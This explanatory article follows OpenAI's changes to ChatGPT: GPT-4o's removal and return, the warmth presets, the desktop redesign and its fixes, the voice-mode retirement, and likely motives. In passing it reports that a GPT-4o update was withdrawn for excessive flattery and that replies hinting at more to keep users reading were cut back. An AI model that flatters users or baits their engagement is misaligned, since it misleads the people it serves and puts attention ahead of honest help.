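OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, giving users little time to prepare. It then brought GPT-4o back, but only for Plus and Pro subscribers. This was probably simple, because OpenAI still had the model and only needed to add it to the menu again. Free users who missed GPT-4o had to make GPT-5 warmer with presets and custom instructions.

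When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that would be hundreds of thousands of people. The share was low partly because free users couldn't choose the model. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back once before, but did not do so again despite a petition with almost 21,000 signatures.

**Presets and tone controls.** Restoring GPT-4o did not help users who wanted GPT-5 itself to be friendlier. OpenAI gave them more control, first with a wider range of presets and then, in December 2025, with the settings for warmth and enthusiasm. TechRadar connected the new settings with the "code red" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared to improve ChatGPT as Google's Gemini caught up. Competition may therefore have mattered as much as the complaints.

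TechRadar's reviewer liked the settings but wanted different personalities for different chats. The merger makes this more pressing, because a user may want ChatGPT to behave one way when telling jokes and another when preparing spreadsheets.

OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT's manner directly. After users complained about replies that hinted at something interesting to keep them reading, OpenAI reduced these teasers, and a writer for TechRadar could already see the difference. Altman also agreed with a user who called humanity ChatGPT's "most distinguishing characteristic". The teaser change is the best precedent for a useful reply to the November complaint, because OpenAI fixed the problem without asking users to adjust their settings. However, the complaint about teasers was much narrower than the November complaint about "every bit of personality".

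The desktop app that OpenAI released on 9 July was the Codex app under ChatGPT's name. According to TechRadar, users could switch between Work and Codex in the corner, and scheduled tasks and plugins had replaced the sidebar's buttons for the library, projects and apps. Ordinary Chat was a minor item in the sidebar. The website was less confusing because it still opened in Chat.

OpenAI corrected much of this within about a week. The technology writer Siegler writes in *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT ChatGPT Again* that the app again opened with a box for messaging ChatGPT and that temporary chats returned. Priyadarshini (2026) adds in *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign* that OpenAI restored the conversation history, synced chats across devices and made switching modes simpler.

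Siegler gave OpenAI credit for its speed but asked why nobody had noticed such obvious problems before the launch. The Apple commentator John Gruber thought this was too generous. OpenAI had moved Chat back to the front but kept Work and Codex in the same app. Two weeks later, Brockman was still planning to remove the Work tab by merging it into ChatGPT.

On 10 November OpenAI gave a month's notice that it would retire Advanced and Standard Voice, leaving GPT-Live, which it had introduced in July. *റിലീസ് കുറിപ്പുകൾ* (2026), the Malayalam edition of OpenAI's release notes, says that use of voice has roughly doubled since July. The company wants to make voice simpler and focus on improving one model. It is working on improvements including more detailed answers, better continuity between conversations and more personalisation.

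Complaints appeared on Reddit and X almost immediately. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describes the people complaining as a small but very vocal group.

OpenAI made one exception, which was to keep live video and screen sharing running on Advanced Voice until GPT-Live can handle them. It offered no such extension to people who preferred how the old modes talked. A missing function is easier to prove than a loss of personality, and it may also matter to people who don't care which voice they hear.

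### When OpenAI gave way

OpenAI's two quickest reversals were GPT-4o's return and the July repairs. In both cases, many people lost something at once, the loss was easy to identify, and OpenAI still had what they wanted. It had to change a menu or a layout, which takes much less work than building a new model.

OpenAI has also reversed a decision about limits. On 29 September it emailed some subscribers about a cut to the $200 Pro plan's limits. A month later it cancelled the cut and doubled the Work and Codex allowance of subscribers who were already on the lower limit. It gave no reason, so it is unclear whether complaints had any influence. People who object to the shared allowance can cite this recent reversal, but people who miss a personality have no equally close example.

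When users disliked ChatGPT's general manner, OpenAI responded by offering settings. Settings make sense when people want opposite things. A reply that one user finds cold may be a relief to another who is tired of reading "You've got this" before every answer.

OpenAI kept to its plans when it believed that nearly everyone had already moved to the replacement, as it said of both GPT-4o in 2026 and the older voice modes. It may be doing the same with GPT-5.6. On the day the merger test began, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans found the change painful and considered GPT-6.2 inferior.

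The merger doesn't closely resemble any of these disputes. Nearly everyone still has the old Chat tab, so OpenAI could keep it for now without much trouble. But only a small group has lost it, which makes a loud protest about the loss less likely, and OpenAI has planned since July to eventually remove the tabs. Both times OpenAI restored something, it kept its larger plan. If testers do dislike the new manner, OpenAI therefore seems more likely to add a setting or adjust the replies than to keep a separate Chat permanently. This is only a guess from a few disputes, all large enough for journalists to notice.

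When OpenAI has let users return to an earlier version in the past, the option has also been temporary. GPT-4o's return lasted about six months. ChatGPT Classic will have lasted less than seven months when it closes in January, and on phones the option to return to the classic interface disappeared within weeks. If testers get the separate Chat back, they would do well to save the instructions and replies they care about while they still have access.

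### Why OpenAI keeps removing old versions

Cost is a plausible reason for the merger, though OpenAI has not cited it. When the company brought back five-hour limits for Plus subscribers in August, Sottiaux said they would help it manage its computing resources, Android Authority reported. Keeping an old model available also takes computing power and staff time that OpenAI could use elsewhere. But cost is a poor explanation for a colder tone, because a warm reply costs about as much as a cold one of the same length from the same model.

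OpenAI cites simplicity more openly than any other reason. With one voice system, its staff have fewer versions to test and improve. But users who liked the old arrangement may find the new one more complicated. In the phone app, for example, starting a new chat can now mean opening a menu or knowing to tap the Home tab twice.

Safety has influenced ChatGPT's personality before. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. When GPT-5 arrived that August, OpenAI described it as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. So some of what users experienced as coldness was deliberate, and OpenAI had a good reason not to reverse all of it. OpenAI has not said anything similar about the merged version, so safety may not explain a change there.

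Critics say OpenAI is putting tasks ahead of conversation because tasks earn more. Siegler argued in July that the company sees its roughly one billion ChatGPT users as less valuable than people who use AI for coding and other agent work. Siegler accepted that this is true of revenue for now, but thought a huge audience could become more valuable if OpenAI succeeds in advertising. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose coding and task products were doing very well.

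Gruber objected to the product, arguing that ChatGPT had far more users than Codex because it was simple and built around a single idea, chat. He would have left ChatGPT alone and renamed Codex "ChatGPT Codex". Siegler, who was less sure that OpenAI was heading in the wrong direction, compared the redesign to Netflix's 2011 attempt to split off its DVD rentals as Qwikster, which angered millions of customers who still rented DVDs. Netflix was right that streaming would win but acted too early. If agents follow the same course, OpenAI's mistake would also be acting too early, though that would be little help to users who only want to talk.

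OpenAI's release notes partly support the critics. The notes for 29 September list 16 changes, including new agents, shared workspaces, coding tools and a $500 plan. None is about the style of ChatGPT's replies. But OpenAI did update conversational features in October. It brought GPT-6 to the Chat tab, which let ChatGPT start answering while it was still thinking, and gave GPT-Live more natural accents and several new voices.
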